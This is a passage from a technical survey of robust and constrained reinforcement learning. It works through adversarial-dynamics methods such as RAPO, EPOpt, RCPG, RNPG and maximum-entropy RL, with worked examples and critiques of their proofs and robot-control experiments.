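q_i = exp(−V_i/λ) / Σ exp(−V_j/λ), with the sum over all m samples

In an untilted batch, every sample has weight 1/m. The divergence of the tilted batch is therefore:

KL = Σ q_i·log(m·q_i) = log m + Σ q_i·log q_i

No weight exceeds one, so the last sum is never positive and the divergence can't exceed log m. It reaches log m only when a single sample has all the weight, as happens when a program takes the lowest value in the batch.

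For m = 10, the limit is log 10, or about 2.30. Suppose ten draws on the ramp give seven successes, two stalls and one fall. Taking the minimum puts all the weight on the fall, which gives a value of 0 and a divergence of 2.30. If the budget is 0.1, that is 23 times the permitted divergence, and the correct value for the same draws is 6.39.

Because of this limit, increasing the budget beyond some point may have no effect. A program can use at most 1.39 with four samples and 2.77 with 16. If the budget is 3, no λ will use it up at either sample size, and the target is the minimum of the batch.

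Kim and Sreenath add that in continuous spaces the divergence of the minimum is infinite. This is true for an adversary that always picks one particular next state. A program that draws a fresh batch of m next states each time is a weaker adversary, because some batches contain nothing very bad. It can choose a next state only if that state appears in the batch, so the state's probability is at most m times its nominal probability. The divergence from the nominal dynamics is therefore again at most log m. If the values vary continuously, always taking the lowest of m draws gives a divergence of exactly log m − (m − 1)/m. For m = 10 this is 1.40, still far more than a budget of 0.1.

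Estimates from samples are too high on average, as with the trap. For the ramp at λ = 5, ten draws give about 6.8 instead of 6.58. Kim and Sreenath note this bias and suggest subtracting a margin that shrinks as m grows.

### Reweighting the simulators

Domain randomisation is the simplest way to use several simulators. At the start of each episode, the program draws parameters such as the robot's mass and friction from a chosen range, and the policy learns to do well on average. Easy and hard settings count equally, so the policy may do badly in a few hard ones if that improves its performance in others.

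*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) runs the policy in many randomly drawn simulators and updates it using only the runs with the lowest returns. The main tests kept the worst tenth. This makes each of those runs ten times as likely as before, so the divergence is log 10, the same as for the minimum of ten samples. Training only on bad runs from the start made learning unstable because the policy had no good runs to learn from, so the first few rounds used all the runs.

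One test of EPOpt varied the torso mass of a simulated one-legged hopper. Ordinary controllers trained at a mass of 3, 6 or 9 became unstable at even slightly different masses. EPOpt trained on masses drawn from a Gaussian with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, and its controller worked at almost every mass tested, with hardly any loss of performance.

RAPO's last step is a softer version of the same idea. It samples recorded state-action pairs, runs each pair through all K simulators for one step, and scores each simulator by the average value of the resulting states. It then shifts weight towards the simulators with low scores, within a separate KL budget. Kim and Sreenath call this Boltzmann reweighting.

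For example, if a policy scores 10, 9, 8 and 5 in four equally weighted simulators, a budget of 0.1 raises the weight of the lowest-scoring simulator from 25% to 45% and lowers that of the highest-scoring one to 14%. Every simulator keeps some weight, whereas EPOpt discards nine-tenths of its runs.

With a budget, the weights would be the same if the scores were 0.10, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.05, because bisection adjusts the multiplier until the budget is used up. So when the simulators are nearly equally hard, noise in the critic could shift a lot of weight. Kim and Sreenath smooth the scores over time, which should help.

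By the chain rule for KL divergence, the total divergence across RAPO's two layers is the divergence of the simulators' weights plus the average divergence of outcomes within each simulator. A designer can therefore split one overall budget between the two layers.

### The Walker2d sweeps

Kim and Sreenath's main test uses Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. They scaled its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value in steps of 0.1. Scales from 0.8 to 1.2 count as inside the training range. They compared RAPO with ordinary PPO, PPO with domain randomisation, RARL and EPOpt, training each method five times with different random seeds.

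Inside the range, RAPO performed similarly to PPO. Outside it, PPO's return collapsed, domain randomisation only slowed the decline, RARL was unstable, and EPOpt was stable but cautious. RAPO kept most of its return even at the extremes. The pattern was the same on a hopper, a half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant", though the methods differed less on the ant.

EPOpt's conservatism is a little surprising, since Rajeswaran and colleagues found that it barely reduced performance. EPOpt's divergence is also only 2.30 over a whole episode, while RAPO's budget renews at every step, so a budget of 0.1 per step adds up to a discounted total of 10 at γ = 0.99. One possible reason is that Kim and Sreenath gave every method the same number of simulated runs, which would have left EPOpt with much less data to learn from if they kept only a tenth of its runs.

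Friction makes no difference at scales of 1.0 and above, so six of the eleven settings in the friction sweep are effectively the same test. In the inertia sweep, the robot did better at a scale of 0.5 than at 0.6. Kim and Sreenath attribute this to the extra weight on hard simulators, but with five seeds it could be chance.

The KL adversary also couldn't choose a scale of 0.5 if the ensemble covers only the training range, because reweighting robots with 0.8 to 1.2 times the normal mass can't produce one with half the normal mass. The results at that scale are good evidence that the policies generalise, but the robust guarantee doesn't cover them.

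### What the ablations show

To find out which part of RAPO matters, Kim and Sreenath removed AdvNet, the simulator reweighting, or both. Removing either one lowered returns outside the training range, and removing both caused the steepest drop. Between 0.9 and 1.1, RAPO did about as well without the reweighting as with it.

The evidence for the reweighting seems sound, but the AdvNet result is harder to interpret. The version without AdvNet finds λ by direct search, which Kim and Sreenath stopped after a limited number of iterations to save computation. The network is supposed to approximate the answer that the search would reach, so it shouldn't be able to beat a search that runs to the end. Each iteration also takes little computation, because it reuses the m stored values and needs no new simulation, and fourteen halvings were enough on the ramp. The ablation may therefore show only that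 the search stopped too early.

They also varied the number of simulators, with m fixed at 16. The table gives the normalised return, which had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.06 across seeds.

| Simulators (K) | Hopper | Walker2d | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

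Most of the benefit came by K = 16. The number of samples mattered even less on the hopper, where going from 4 to 32 samples raised the return only from 0.74 to 0.77. A rough estimate of the worst case seems good enough there.

RAPO needs more computation than its competitors. With 16 simulators, it runs about 16 additional simulated steps for each recorded step. Kim and Sreenath matched the methods by recorded steps, so PPO didn't get the extra simulation. Mankowitz and colleagues had tested whether extra training would help their ordinary controller by training it for three times as long, and found no improvement. A similar check would have made the RAPO comparison more convincing.

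### Carrying a payload on a cable

In the harder test, a simulated quadrotor carries a payload on a flexible cable, and the controller has to make the payload follow a looping path. In training, the payload weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The test outside this range used a 0.5 kg payload, nearly twice the quadrotor's mass, and a 1 m cable, and the random forces and torques on the quadrotor were up to twice as large as in training.

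| Method | Crashes outside training range | Error outside it (cm) | Error inside it (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO's error barely grows outside the training range, and RAPO loses almost no accuracy inside it. The errors are averaged over successful flights only, which probably understates RAPO's lead because the other methods' worst flights are excluded.

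The crash rates are weaker evidence. A crash means touching the ground, tilting by more than 60 degrees or straying more than a metre from the path, and Kim and Sreenath report that the rates come from 20 episodes. A controller with a true crash rate of 14% would complete 20 flights without a crash about one time in twenty. RAPO is clearly safer than PPO, which crashed in 8 of 20, but 20 flights are too few to show whether RAPO is also safer than domain randomisation. Each crash in 20 episodes adds 5 percentage points, so Kim and Sreenath must have calculated at least the rates of 12% and 16% in some other way.

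All of these experiments were simulated, and the payload, the cable and the walker's physical parameters stayed fixed throughout each episode. RAPO's theory assumes rectangularity, which would let the adversary make the robot heavy at one step and light at the next. Kim and Sreenath acknowledge this mismatch and point out that the random forces on the quadrotor do change at every step, but those forces are not chosen to exploit the policy's weaknesses.

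A fixed error is easier to handle than the rectangular worst case, so the tests provide good evidence about robustness to ordinary modelling errors but little about the robust value that RAPO's targets estimate. A researcher could measure that value more directly by running the trained controllers in a simulator that resamples next states as EWoK does.

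## A robust policy that must also respect a cost limit

A delivery robot that carries glass might reach its destination quickly but break too much on the way. A constrained Markov decision process addresses this by giving each step a cost as well as a reward, and requiring that the policy's expected total discounted cost, C, not exceed a limit d. The designer then doesn't have to decide in advance how much reward one breakage is worth, as they would if they subtracted breakages from the reward.

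Suppose the robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 with expected damage of 3, or a slow route, which earns 7 with expected damage of 1, and expected damage may not exceed 2. The best policy chooses each route with probability 1/2, which earns 8.5 on average with expected damage of 2. The damage limit has its own Lagrange multiplier, β, which is the reward subtracted per unit of damage. At β = 1.5 the two routes score the same, because 10 − 1.5 × 3 and 7 − 1.5 × 1 both equal 5.5. Raising the limit by 0.1 would let the robot earn another 0.15 on average.

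With adversarial dynamics, the problem becomes:

max over π of min over q in U of R(π, q), subject to C(π, q) ≤ d for every q in U

The dynamics that lower the return most may not be the ones that raise the damage most, so *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) defines a separate worst case for the reward and for each constraint. The limit applies only to the expected total damage, so it permits rare but heavy damage. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with peak costs instead.

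### Moving probability from the best outcome to the worst

*Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020) combines cost limits with adversarial dynamics. At each state and action, the adversary can replace the nominal next-state distribution p with any distribution q whose L1 distance from it, Σ |q(s′) − p(s′)|, is at most δ. This distance is twice the total variation. To find the worst case, a program sorts the next states by value, adds δ/2 to the probability of the worst one, and removes the same amount from the best, continuing with the next best if the best runs out of probability.

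On the ramp, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), V = (10, 5, 0) and a budget of 0.4, the adversary moves 0.2 of probability from the top to the fall. This gives q = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and lowers the mean from 8 to 6. q sums to one without a normalising constant because the adversary adds as much probability as it removes. Each extra 0.1 of budget lowers the mean by 0.5, so λ is 5 per unit of L1 distance. λ drops to 2.5 once the budget passes 1.4, because the top then has no probability left to move.

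Unlike a KL adversary, an L1 adversary can introduce outcomes with zero nominal probability. If the robot never fell in the simulator, so that p = (0.8, 0.2, 0), an L1 adversary with the same budget would still make it fall 20% of the time.

Russel and colleagues set the budget from data. At 90% confidence, with n recorded transitions from a state and action, the formula is:

δ = √[ (2/n) · log( 10 · |S||A| · 2^|S| ) ]

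The budget shrinks as data accumulate, but the factor 2^|S| makes it large when there are many states. With 100 states, four actions and 100 observations, δ is about 1.25, where the largest possible L1 distance is 2.

### Training inside the worst case

Robust constrained policy gradient (RCPG), the algorithm of Russel and colleagues, trains the policy on episodes that follow the adversary's dynamics. In terms of rewards, it works as follows:

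1. The policy picks an action, and the program records the reward and the damage.
2. The program computes the worst permitted next-state distribution for that state and action, and draws the next state from it.
3. At the end of the episode, the program works backwards to find the return and the damage from each step onward.
4. It adjusts the probability of each action taken, using the return minus β times the damage as the score.
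5. It raises β if the damage exceeded d and lowers β otherwise, but never below zero.

The published pseudocode uses costs, and it adds a gradient that the derivation subtracts. The program changes β more slowly than it changes the policy, so the policy has time to adapt to each value of β. Russel and colleagues say that standard proof techniques then give convergence to a local saddle point. The policy and β are optimized in opposite directions, and at this point no small change in either one alone improves the objective in its own direction.

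Step 2 needs a single distribution, but the derivation contains two, one that is worst for the return and one that is worst for the damage. Russel and colleagues argue that in reality reward and damage come from the same trajectory, so the designer should pick whichever worst case matters more and use it for both. Using one distribution is reasonable for simulating an episode, but it weakens the guarantee, because a policy that meets its damage limit under the dynamics that are worst for the return may exceed that limit under other dynamics.

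They tested RCPG on an inventory problem, in which a shop orders stock to meet random demand, with 100 samples for each state and action. A non-robust policy with no limit had a slightly higher expected return than the robust ones. Of the robust policies, the one with a limit had a higher return than the one without. A limit can't raise the best achievable return, so the robust policy without one had probably not finished learning. They plotted only returns, so readers can't tell whether the policy with a limit respected it.

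A follow-up, *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2021), adds an actor-critic version that recomputes the worst-case transition from a learned value function at every step.

### What a one-sided adversary misses

In *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens (2023) raised three objections to RCPG. The first is that RCPG's adversary attacks the value or the cost, while the policy is trained to improve a combination of the two.

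Suppose an action leads to state A, with value 10 and cost 4, or to state B, with value 6 and cost 0. The policy's objective is value minus β times cost, with β = 2. An adversary that considers only value favours B, where value is lower. But A is worse for the policy, because the objective is 2 at A and 6 at B.

If the two states are equally likely under the nominal dynamics and the L1 budget is 0.4, the difference is large:

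| Adversary | Probability of A | Value | Cost | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Attacks value | 0.3 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Attacks combined score | 0.7 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The combined problem is easier with the value adversary than with no adversary. If the limit were 2.5, the policy would appear to meet it comfortably in training, even though some permitted dynamics would push the cost over the limit.

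An adversary that attacks cost would also choose A here, but it won't always choose the state with the lowest combined score. A third state, C, with value 7 and cost 3 would have a combined score of 1, the lowest of the three. The value adversary would still choose B, and the cost adversary would still choose A.

Bossens's second objection is that RCPG trains against the full worst case from the first episode, when the policy may not yet be able to do the task. The third is that the worst case can change abruptly. Suppose stalling on the ramp is worth 0.1 and falling is worth 0. The L1 adversary then puts its extra probability on the fall, giving (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). If the critic revises the value of a fall to 0.2, all the extra probability moves to the stall, giving (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). With exponential tilting at λ = 5, the same revision would change the ratio of the two probabilities by only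 4%. An L1 adversary can also send the robot to any state, so it can put its extra probability on the same badly estimated state from every state and action at once.

### The price of damage and the price of divergence

Bossens's simpler remedy, RCPG with a robust Lagrangian, changes only step 2. The program sorts next states by V − βC instead of by V alone, then moves probability as before. This answers the first objection but not the other two. The worst case now depends on β, so it can also jump when β changes. For example, states A and B tie at β = 1, so the adversary switches from B to A as β passes 1.

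His second algorithm, adversarial RCPG, replaces the sorting with a neural network that learns the distribution q by gradient descent. The network needs a multiplier to keep it within its budget, so training now involves two. (Bossens writes λ for the first and λ_adv for the second.)

| | β | λ |
|---|---|---|
| What it prices | Damage done by the policy | Distance of q from p |
| When it rises | The policy exceeds its limit d | The adversary exceeds its budget δ |
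| Effect of a large value | A more careful policy | A weaker adversary |

The adversary minimises the combined objective plus its own penalty:

R − β·(C − d) + λ·( ‖q − p‖₁ − δ )

The term in β comes from the policy's objective, but the larger β is, the more the adversary gains by causing damage. At β = 2 the combined scores of A and B differ by 4, so the λ that matches an L1 budget is 2. At β = 5 the scores are −10 and 6, and the matching λ is 8. A fixed λ of 3 would stop the adversary from moving any probability at β = 2 and let it move all of it at β = 5. Tuning λ once and then letting β vary therefore unintentionally changes the adversary's strength.

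### Adversarial RCPG step by step

Training begins by fitting the adversary's network to the nominal dynamics, so the policy first meets an ordinary environment. Each episode then has five steps:

1. The policy picks each action, and the adversary's network supplies a distribution from which the program draws the next state.
2. The program computes the combined score, V − βC, along the episode.
3. It updates the policy towards actions with high combined scores, and updates β as in RCPG.
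4. It updates the adversary's network to make next states with high combined scores less likely, and to reduce any distance from p beyond the budget.
5. It raises λ if the adversary exceeded its budget in the states visited, and lowers λ otherwise.

The network's output layer always produces probabilities that sum to one, so every version of the adversary describes a possible environment.

In step 4, the program measures excess distance on a random batch of states and actions. Bossens chose this because the adversary controls which states come next. If the program measured distance only along the episode, the adversary could reduce its penalty by steering the robot to states where its distance was already small, without moving closer to p elsewhere. Step 5 uses the visited states because it changes only the multiplier. All states and actions share one λ to keep the method manageable in large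 problems, and Bossens reports that the adversary still stayed within its separate budgets in practice.

He also proves two theorems. One shows that the policy's update follows the gradient of the combined objective for any fixed dynamics, because the reward minus β times the cost is itself an ordinary reward. The other gives the matching gradient for the adversary. Neither shows that the policy and the adversary converge, and the adversary's network may miss the true worst case, as with the force adversaries trained alongside robot controllers.

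### Tests on a shop and two grids

In each experiment, Bossens first used data from a random policy to estimate p and the budgets, then trained each algorithm for 5,000 episodes, and finally tested the trained policies under changed dynamics. He repeated the training 20 times and ran each policy 50 times in each test setting.

In the inventory task, the shop may exceed its purchasing limit by about one item every ten steps. The tests used nine demand distributions. The other two tasks use a 5-by-5 grid with costly cells between the start and the goal. In the first, six grey cells cost 1 each and the limit is 3. In the second, seven grey cells cost 0.1 each, four red cells cost 1 each, and the limit is 0.4. The "A" tests varied the chance that a move succeeds. Test 1B randomly shifted the outcomes of some moves. In test 2B, half of all moves failed, and every failed move went in a harmful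 direction.

The table gives the penalised return, which is the return minus 500 times any cost above the limit.

| Method | Inventory | Grid 1A | Grid 1B | Grid 2A | Grid 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial RCPG | −3,059 | −77 | −72 | −48 | −1,437 |
| RCPG, robust Lagrangian | 32 | −191 | −274 | −317 | −1,451 |
| RCPG, attacks value | −3,843 | −4,826 | −4,751 | −276 | −1,825 |
| RCPG, attacks cost | −7,812 | −200 | −735 | −31 | −1,259 |
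| Cost limit, no adversary | −3,977 | −134 | −124 | −259 | −1,682 |
| No limit, no adversary | −28,092 | −9,444 | −8,686 | −512 | −2,396 |

Adversarial RCPG was in the top two in every test, which is Bossens's main evidence for it, but it came first only on the first grid. Its second place in the inventory task is weak evidence, because the method with no adversary is only 918 behind and the reported margin of error is about 1,340. Combining value and cost clearly helped in that task. Bossens suggests that sudden changes in the worst case do less harm there because the shop can reach any stock level from any other.

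On the first grid, all three versions of RCPG did worse than training with the cost limit and no adversary, and none found a path to the goal. The version whose adversary targets cost stayed within the limit by never reaching the goal. It scored exactly −200 in every run of test 1A, apparently losing one point for each of the 200 steps. Adversarial RCPG, which introduces the worst case gradually, reached the goal and stayed under the limit even under severe disturbances. These results are the best support for the second and third objections.

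On the second grid, the cost adversary came first in both tests. Bossens attributes this to avoiding damage being harder there than finding the goal. The budgets were also much smaller, between 0.03 and 0.085, compared with 0.25 to 0.7 on the first grid, so starting with the worst case was less disruptive. But budgets that small don't cover the tests, because every move succeeded in the data and lowering the success rate to 50% is an L1 distance of 1. The uncertainty set therefore doesn't explain the good results in test 2B, which are evidence of general caution.

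All these tasks have few states. For larger control problems, Bossens points to R3C, a method from Mankowitz and other colleagues. Like the robot-control method with three simulators, R3C takes the worst result from a short list, but separately for value and cost.

### When no price gives the right policy

RCPG and both of Bossens's algorithms search for a weight β on damage at which the best policy also meets the limit. Without an adversary, such a weight exists whenever some policy keeps damage strictly below the limit. This property, called strong duality, relies on being able to mix policies, as in the coin toss between two routes. A single policy that randomises at each step can match the average return and damage of the coin toss.

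With an adversary, the worst-case dynamics depend on the policy, so strong duality can fail. In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) conclude that methods that weight the cost by a Lagrange multiplier may therefore not find the best policy within the cost limit. They also point out that robust value iteration can't find the best policy for a given multiplier, because the worst-case dynamics for return and for cost can differ. They cite an earlier method that keeps strong duality by picking a whole policy at random from a set, but it has no bound on the number of iterations it needs.

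Their own method, RNPG, has no price to adjust. Writing J for the worst-case task cost, it minimises the larger of two numbers:

max{ J/w, worst excess over any limit + ξ }

The constant w is large, and ξ is a safety margin. If the policy exceeds a limit by a lot, the second number is larger and the update reduces the violation. Once the policy is safely inside its limits, the first number is larger and the update improves the task. The margin matters because the switch doesn't happen exactly at the limit. With J = 20, w = 100 and no margin, the algorithm would go back to improving the task while the policy was still 0.2 over the limit.

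If the best policy meets its limits with a known slack of at least ξ, RNPG needs a number of iterations proportional to 1/(ξ²ε²) to find a policy that breaks no limit and is within ε of the best. If the slack is unknown, the number grows as 1/ε⁴ and the policy may exceed a limit by up to ε. Both results assume a subroutine that computes the worst-case return and damage of any policy, which is realistic for rectangular sets in small problems.

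The main alternative is to guess a target for the task cost, look for a policy that meets both the target and the limits, and refine the target by binary search. Ganguly and colleagues report that this method took 1.9 to 3.9 times as long as RNPG on four small problems at γ = 0.9. They also say that binary search can fail when the estimates of worst-case values are noisy.

### Mirror descent for both players

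*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) keeps the Lagrange multiplier on the cost limit but changes how the policy and the adversary learn. In mirror descent, each update improves the objective minus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. With a KL penalty, the update multiplies each action's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its combined score, then renormalises. The adversary updates its transition model in the same way, but to worsen the objective, and stays inside its uncertainty set. The penalty applies to each update separately, so it is different from the adversary's budget, which limits the model's total distance from p.

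They also tried an "augmented" price, which adds the current excess damage to β so that the price responds before β has caught up.

Their guarantees depend on how much the algorithm knows:

| Setting | Error after T iterations or samples |
|---|---|
| Exact values and gradients | Proportional to 1/T |
| Exact, with a bonus for random actions | Shrinks exponentially in T |
| Values estimated from samples | Proportional to 1/T^(1/3), ignoring logarithms |

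The exponential rate describes convergence to the best policy for the objective that includes the bonus, which may not be the best policy for the original objective. At the sampled rate, halving the error takes eight times as many samples. That result bounds the average return and damage over all rounds of training, so individual policies can exceed the limit. It also assumes the adversary's updates use exact gradients.

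The conditions require the uncertainty set to be convex and rectangular. For the sampled result, its L1 radius must also be of order (1 − γ)⁴ divided by the logarithm of the number of actions. If we ignore the unknown constant, the radius is about 0.0001 for γ = 0.9, two actions and one cost limit, which is thousands of times smaller than the budgets on Bossens's first grid.

Bossens and Nitanda also assume that for every permitted model, some policy meets the limits with room to spare. They say this implies strong duality, which is true for each model separately. Ganguly and colleagues say that strict feasibility is not enough when one policy has to face all the models. Bossens and Nitanda's assumption doesn't even ensure that a single policy can meet the limits under every model. Suppose the left route does damage of 1 in a left wind and none in a right wind, the right route does the reverse,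 and the limit is 0.4. A robot that knows the wind can avoid all damage, but one that doesn't can't guarantee expected damage below 0.5.

Bossens and Nitanda ran experiments on a cart-pole with a limit on the cart's average speed, an inventory task, and a version of the inventory task with three kinds of stock and a limit for each. They trained every method ten times and tested it at 11 levels of distortion. The table compares the augmented method with and without the adversary after the longer of two training periods. Each cell gives the mean penalised return, followed by the result in the worst test environment.

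| Task | No adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 35.0 (−28.3) | 36.5 (13.1) |
| Inventory | −838 (−939) | −838 (−940) |
| Three-item inventory | −1,146 (−4,664) | −928 (−3,118) |

On the cart-pole, the adversary hardly changed the mean but removed the bad worst case. In the simple inventory task, where every method broke the cost limit, the adversary made no difference with the augmented Lagrangian and worsened the mean to −932 with the ordinary one.

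Mirror descent itself mainly sped up training. After 20,000 steps on the cart-pole, robust mirror descent with the ordinary penalty for exceeding the cost limit scored 34.3, while robust PPO with the same kind of penalty scored −39.4. After 200,000 steps, they scored 37.3 and 32.1. The test distortions all lay within the set the adversary used in training, and Bossens and Nitanda caution that even their hardest test may not have been the true worst case.

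## Robustness from random actions, without a trained adversary

The delivery robot could hedge against a wet floor by taking the carpet some of the time. If it takes the tiles 62% of the time and the carpet 38%, its average return in the simulator is 9.31, slightly below the 9.5 it gets by always taking the tiles. When the floor is wet, the mixture averages 8.38, compared with 8 for always taking the tiles.

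Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning produces such mixtures by paying the policy for being unpredictable. Its objective is:

J(π; p, r) = E[ Σ r(s,a) + τ·H(π(·|s)) ]

H is the entropy of the policy's choice in state s, −Σ π(a|s)·log π(a|s). It is zero when the policy always picks the same action and log 2, or 0.69, when it picks between two actions with equal probability. The temperature τ is the reward added per unit of entropy. For a single decision, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), which gives the 62% above at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1.

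The maximum entropy objective contains no adversary, and popular algorithms such as soft actor-critic already use it. Researchers had long suspected that it makes policies robust. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) set out to prove this and to identify which changes in dynamics the policies can withstand.

### From changed dynamics to action entropy

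The theorem covers tasks with T steps, no discounting and τ = 1. The adversary may choose any transition distribution q that satisfies:

E[ Σ over t of log Σ over a′,s′ of p(s′|s_t,a′) / q(s′|s_t,a′) ] ≤ ε

The expectation is over the states the policy visits under the nominal dynamics p. The inner sum covers every action and next state, and becomes an integral when these are continuous. The budget ε applies to the whole task, so the adversary can make large changes at a few steps or small ones at many. Making a normally likely transition rare uses a lot of the budget. Unlike an adversary limited by KL(q‖p), this one can introduce outcomes that never happen in the simulator.

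Every reward must be positive, and the entropy of the next state must be finite. The designer also has to train the policy on a different, "pessimistic" reward:

r̄ = (1/T)·log r(s,a) + H(s′|s,a)

The second term is the entropy of the nominal next-state distribution. The designer can ignore it if the noise is the same everywhere, but otherwise needs a good model of the dynamics to compute it.

The proof first turns changed dynamics into a changed reward. The return under q equals an average over nominal runs, with each run weighted by the product of its ratios q/p. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and applying this fact twice gives:

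log E_q[ Σ r ] ≥ E_p[ Σ (1/T)·log r − Σ log(p/q) ] + log T

The right-hand side involves only nominal runs. The adversary's influence is now the term log(p/q), which acts like a deduction from the reward at each step. The result also becomes a lower bound at this point.

Next, the proof replaces the limit ε with a penalty whose multiplier is 1. The adversary then minimises the expected value of −log(p/q) + log Σ (p/q), where the sum is the same as in the constraint.

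The last step evaluates that minimum, which is the joint entropy of the action and the next state. It splits into the action entropy, which is the maximum-entropy bonus, and the transition entropy, which is the second term of r̄. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that:

min over q of J(π; q, r) ≥ exp( J(π; p, r̄) + log T )

### Two gaps in the proof

This inequality is incorrect as printed. A counterexample is a task with one step, a reward of 1, a single possible next state and two equally likely actions. The adversary can change nothing, so the left-hand side is 1 + log 2, or about 1.69. The right-hand side is exp(log 2), which is 2.

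The error is in the proof's second step, which replaces a budget with a penalty but doesn't subtract the multiplier times the budget, as the dual formula for the ramp does. With ε subtracted inside the exponential, the bound holds. In the example, the smallest possible ε is log 2, and the corrected bound is 1, which equals the return. The correction makes the guaranteed return much smaller, but for a fixed ε it doesn't change which policy maximises the bound, so maximum-entropy training still maximises a lower bound on the robust objective.

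The proof also drops the requirement that q sum to one. Eysenbach and Levine argue that adding a suitable constant to log(p/q) for each state and action restores the sum without affecting the objective, but this works only if the constant is the same for every action. The adversary's unconstrained solution makes q proportional to 1/π(a|s), with equal weight on every next state that p allows. If the policy picks two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the weights for the second action add up to four times those for the first, so the weights can't sum to one for both actions. Dropping the requirement does not invalidate a lower bound, because removing a restriction on the adversary can only lower the minimum.

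That solution also shows how loose the bound is. The adversary spreads the next state evenly without regard to the robot's rewards, because the first step moved those rewards into an average over nominal runs.

### A push and a doubled variance

In one of Eysenbach and Levine's examples, the state and the action are each a number between −10 and 10, and the next state is Gaussian with variance 1 around a linear function of the two. The reward is s², so the pessimistic reward is (2/T)·log|s|, leaving out the constant noise entropy. The adversary doubles the variance and pushes the mean by h. Its dynamics are certain to be in the set if:

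½h² + log(2√(2π)) + log 20 ≤ ε/T

The constants add up to 4.61, so a push of h = 1 needs a budget of 5.11 per step. (The paper gives log(8√π) for the first constant because of an error in the integral.)

Eysenbach and Levine note that the adversary has to raise the variance, because the integral they take over all real numbers is otherwise infinite. By that calculation, the uncertainty set doesn't contain the nominal dynamics, which is odd. A designer who wanted protection against small errors would not choose such a set.

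Under the corrected bound, the guaranteed return is T times the geometric mean of the rewards, multiplied by exp(total entropy − ε), where total entropy includes both actions and transitions. In this example, the entropy is at most 4.41 per step, even for a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. Covering a push of 1 therefore halves the guarantee at every step, so over ten steps it falls to about a thousandth of T times the geometric mean.

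The geometric mean is also sensitive to a single low reward. Nine rewards of 1 and one of 0.001 add up to 9.001, but ten times their geometric mean is 5.01. A single reward of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so the theorem doesn't cover tasks that give a reward only on completion.

### Who sets the budget

In methods with an explicit penalty on transition divergence, the designer chooses the divergence and the weight of the penalty. Here the form of the set is fixed, and Eysenbach and Levine derive ε from the trained policy. For discrete actions and states, they show that ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy. They recommend raising τ to get a larger set, since a higher τ makes the policy more random.

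The link is indirect, however. The same τ can produce very different entropies in different tasks, or in different states of one task, depending on how much the actions' values differ. The set also depends on which states the policy visits. With the missing term restored, each additional unit of ε divides the guaranteed return by about 2.7.

Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set differs from the usual KL and H-infinity sets, and that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust to those. They present the method as simple, but not necessarily the best.

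### Obstacles, moved targets and heavier robots

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In one, they trained two policies with the same code to push a puck to a goal on an empty table with a simulated robot arm. One policy had an entropy weight of 0.01 and the other 0.00001. For the test, they added an obstacle of three blocks, each 3 cm wide, roughly halfway along the puck's usual path. Over 100 test episodes, the policy with the smaller weight, which was nearly deterministic, almost always hit the obstacle. The high-entropy policy often went around it because it had learned many routes.

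In another test, the puck was moved by a random displacement 20 steps into the episode. Every policy did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest entropy weight handled large displacements.

In the hardest test, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole. For each policy, a search algorithm looked for the worst place to move the hole. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved slightly. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond that neither did. Because the search targeted each policy separately, this is better evidence about worst cases than a test with random changes.

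Adding noise to an ordinary policy doesn't provide the same robustness. In a navigation task with costly regions near the start, the maximum-entropy policy acted almost deterministically until it had passed them, then varied its route. It often got around a new L-shaped obstacle. An ordinary policy with Gaussian noise added to its actions could get around the obstacle, but only by entering the costly regions.

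Eysenbach and Levine compared maximum-entropy training with two methods designed for robustness by Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, in which an adversary interferes with the action. They changed the masses of simulated robots, including a half-cheetah, a hopper and a walker, and averaged 30 episodes for each of five training runs. They judged maximum-entropy training with a large entropy weight to be at least competitive with both methods, and possibly better. It is also simpler because, unlike RARL, it has no second network to train.

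This comparison between entropy and an adversary is also a comparison between learning algorithms, because soft actor-critic is newer than the algorithm the adversarial methods use. To check whether this affected the results, Eysenbach and Levine gave the adversarial methods larger networks, a second critic or more exploration. Most of these changes helped little, but with a larger network, the method that replaces actions became the best on heavy hoppers, so entropy does not consistently outperform an adversary.

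None of these results tests the theorem closely. Robot simulators of this kind are normally deterministic, so their transition entropy is not finite, and Eysenbach and Levine don't mention applying the required logarithm to the rewards. In another test, they changed the observations so that a button in a box appeared to have moved, which is a sensor error rather than transition noise. The experiments support the simpler explanation that a policy with several ways of doing a task can still succeed when one of them stops working.

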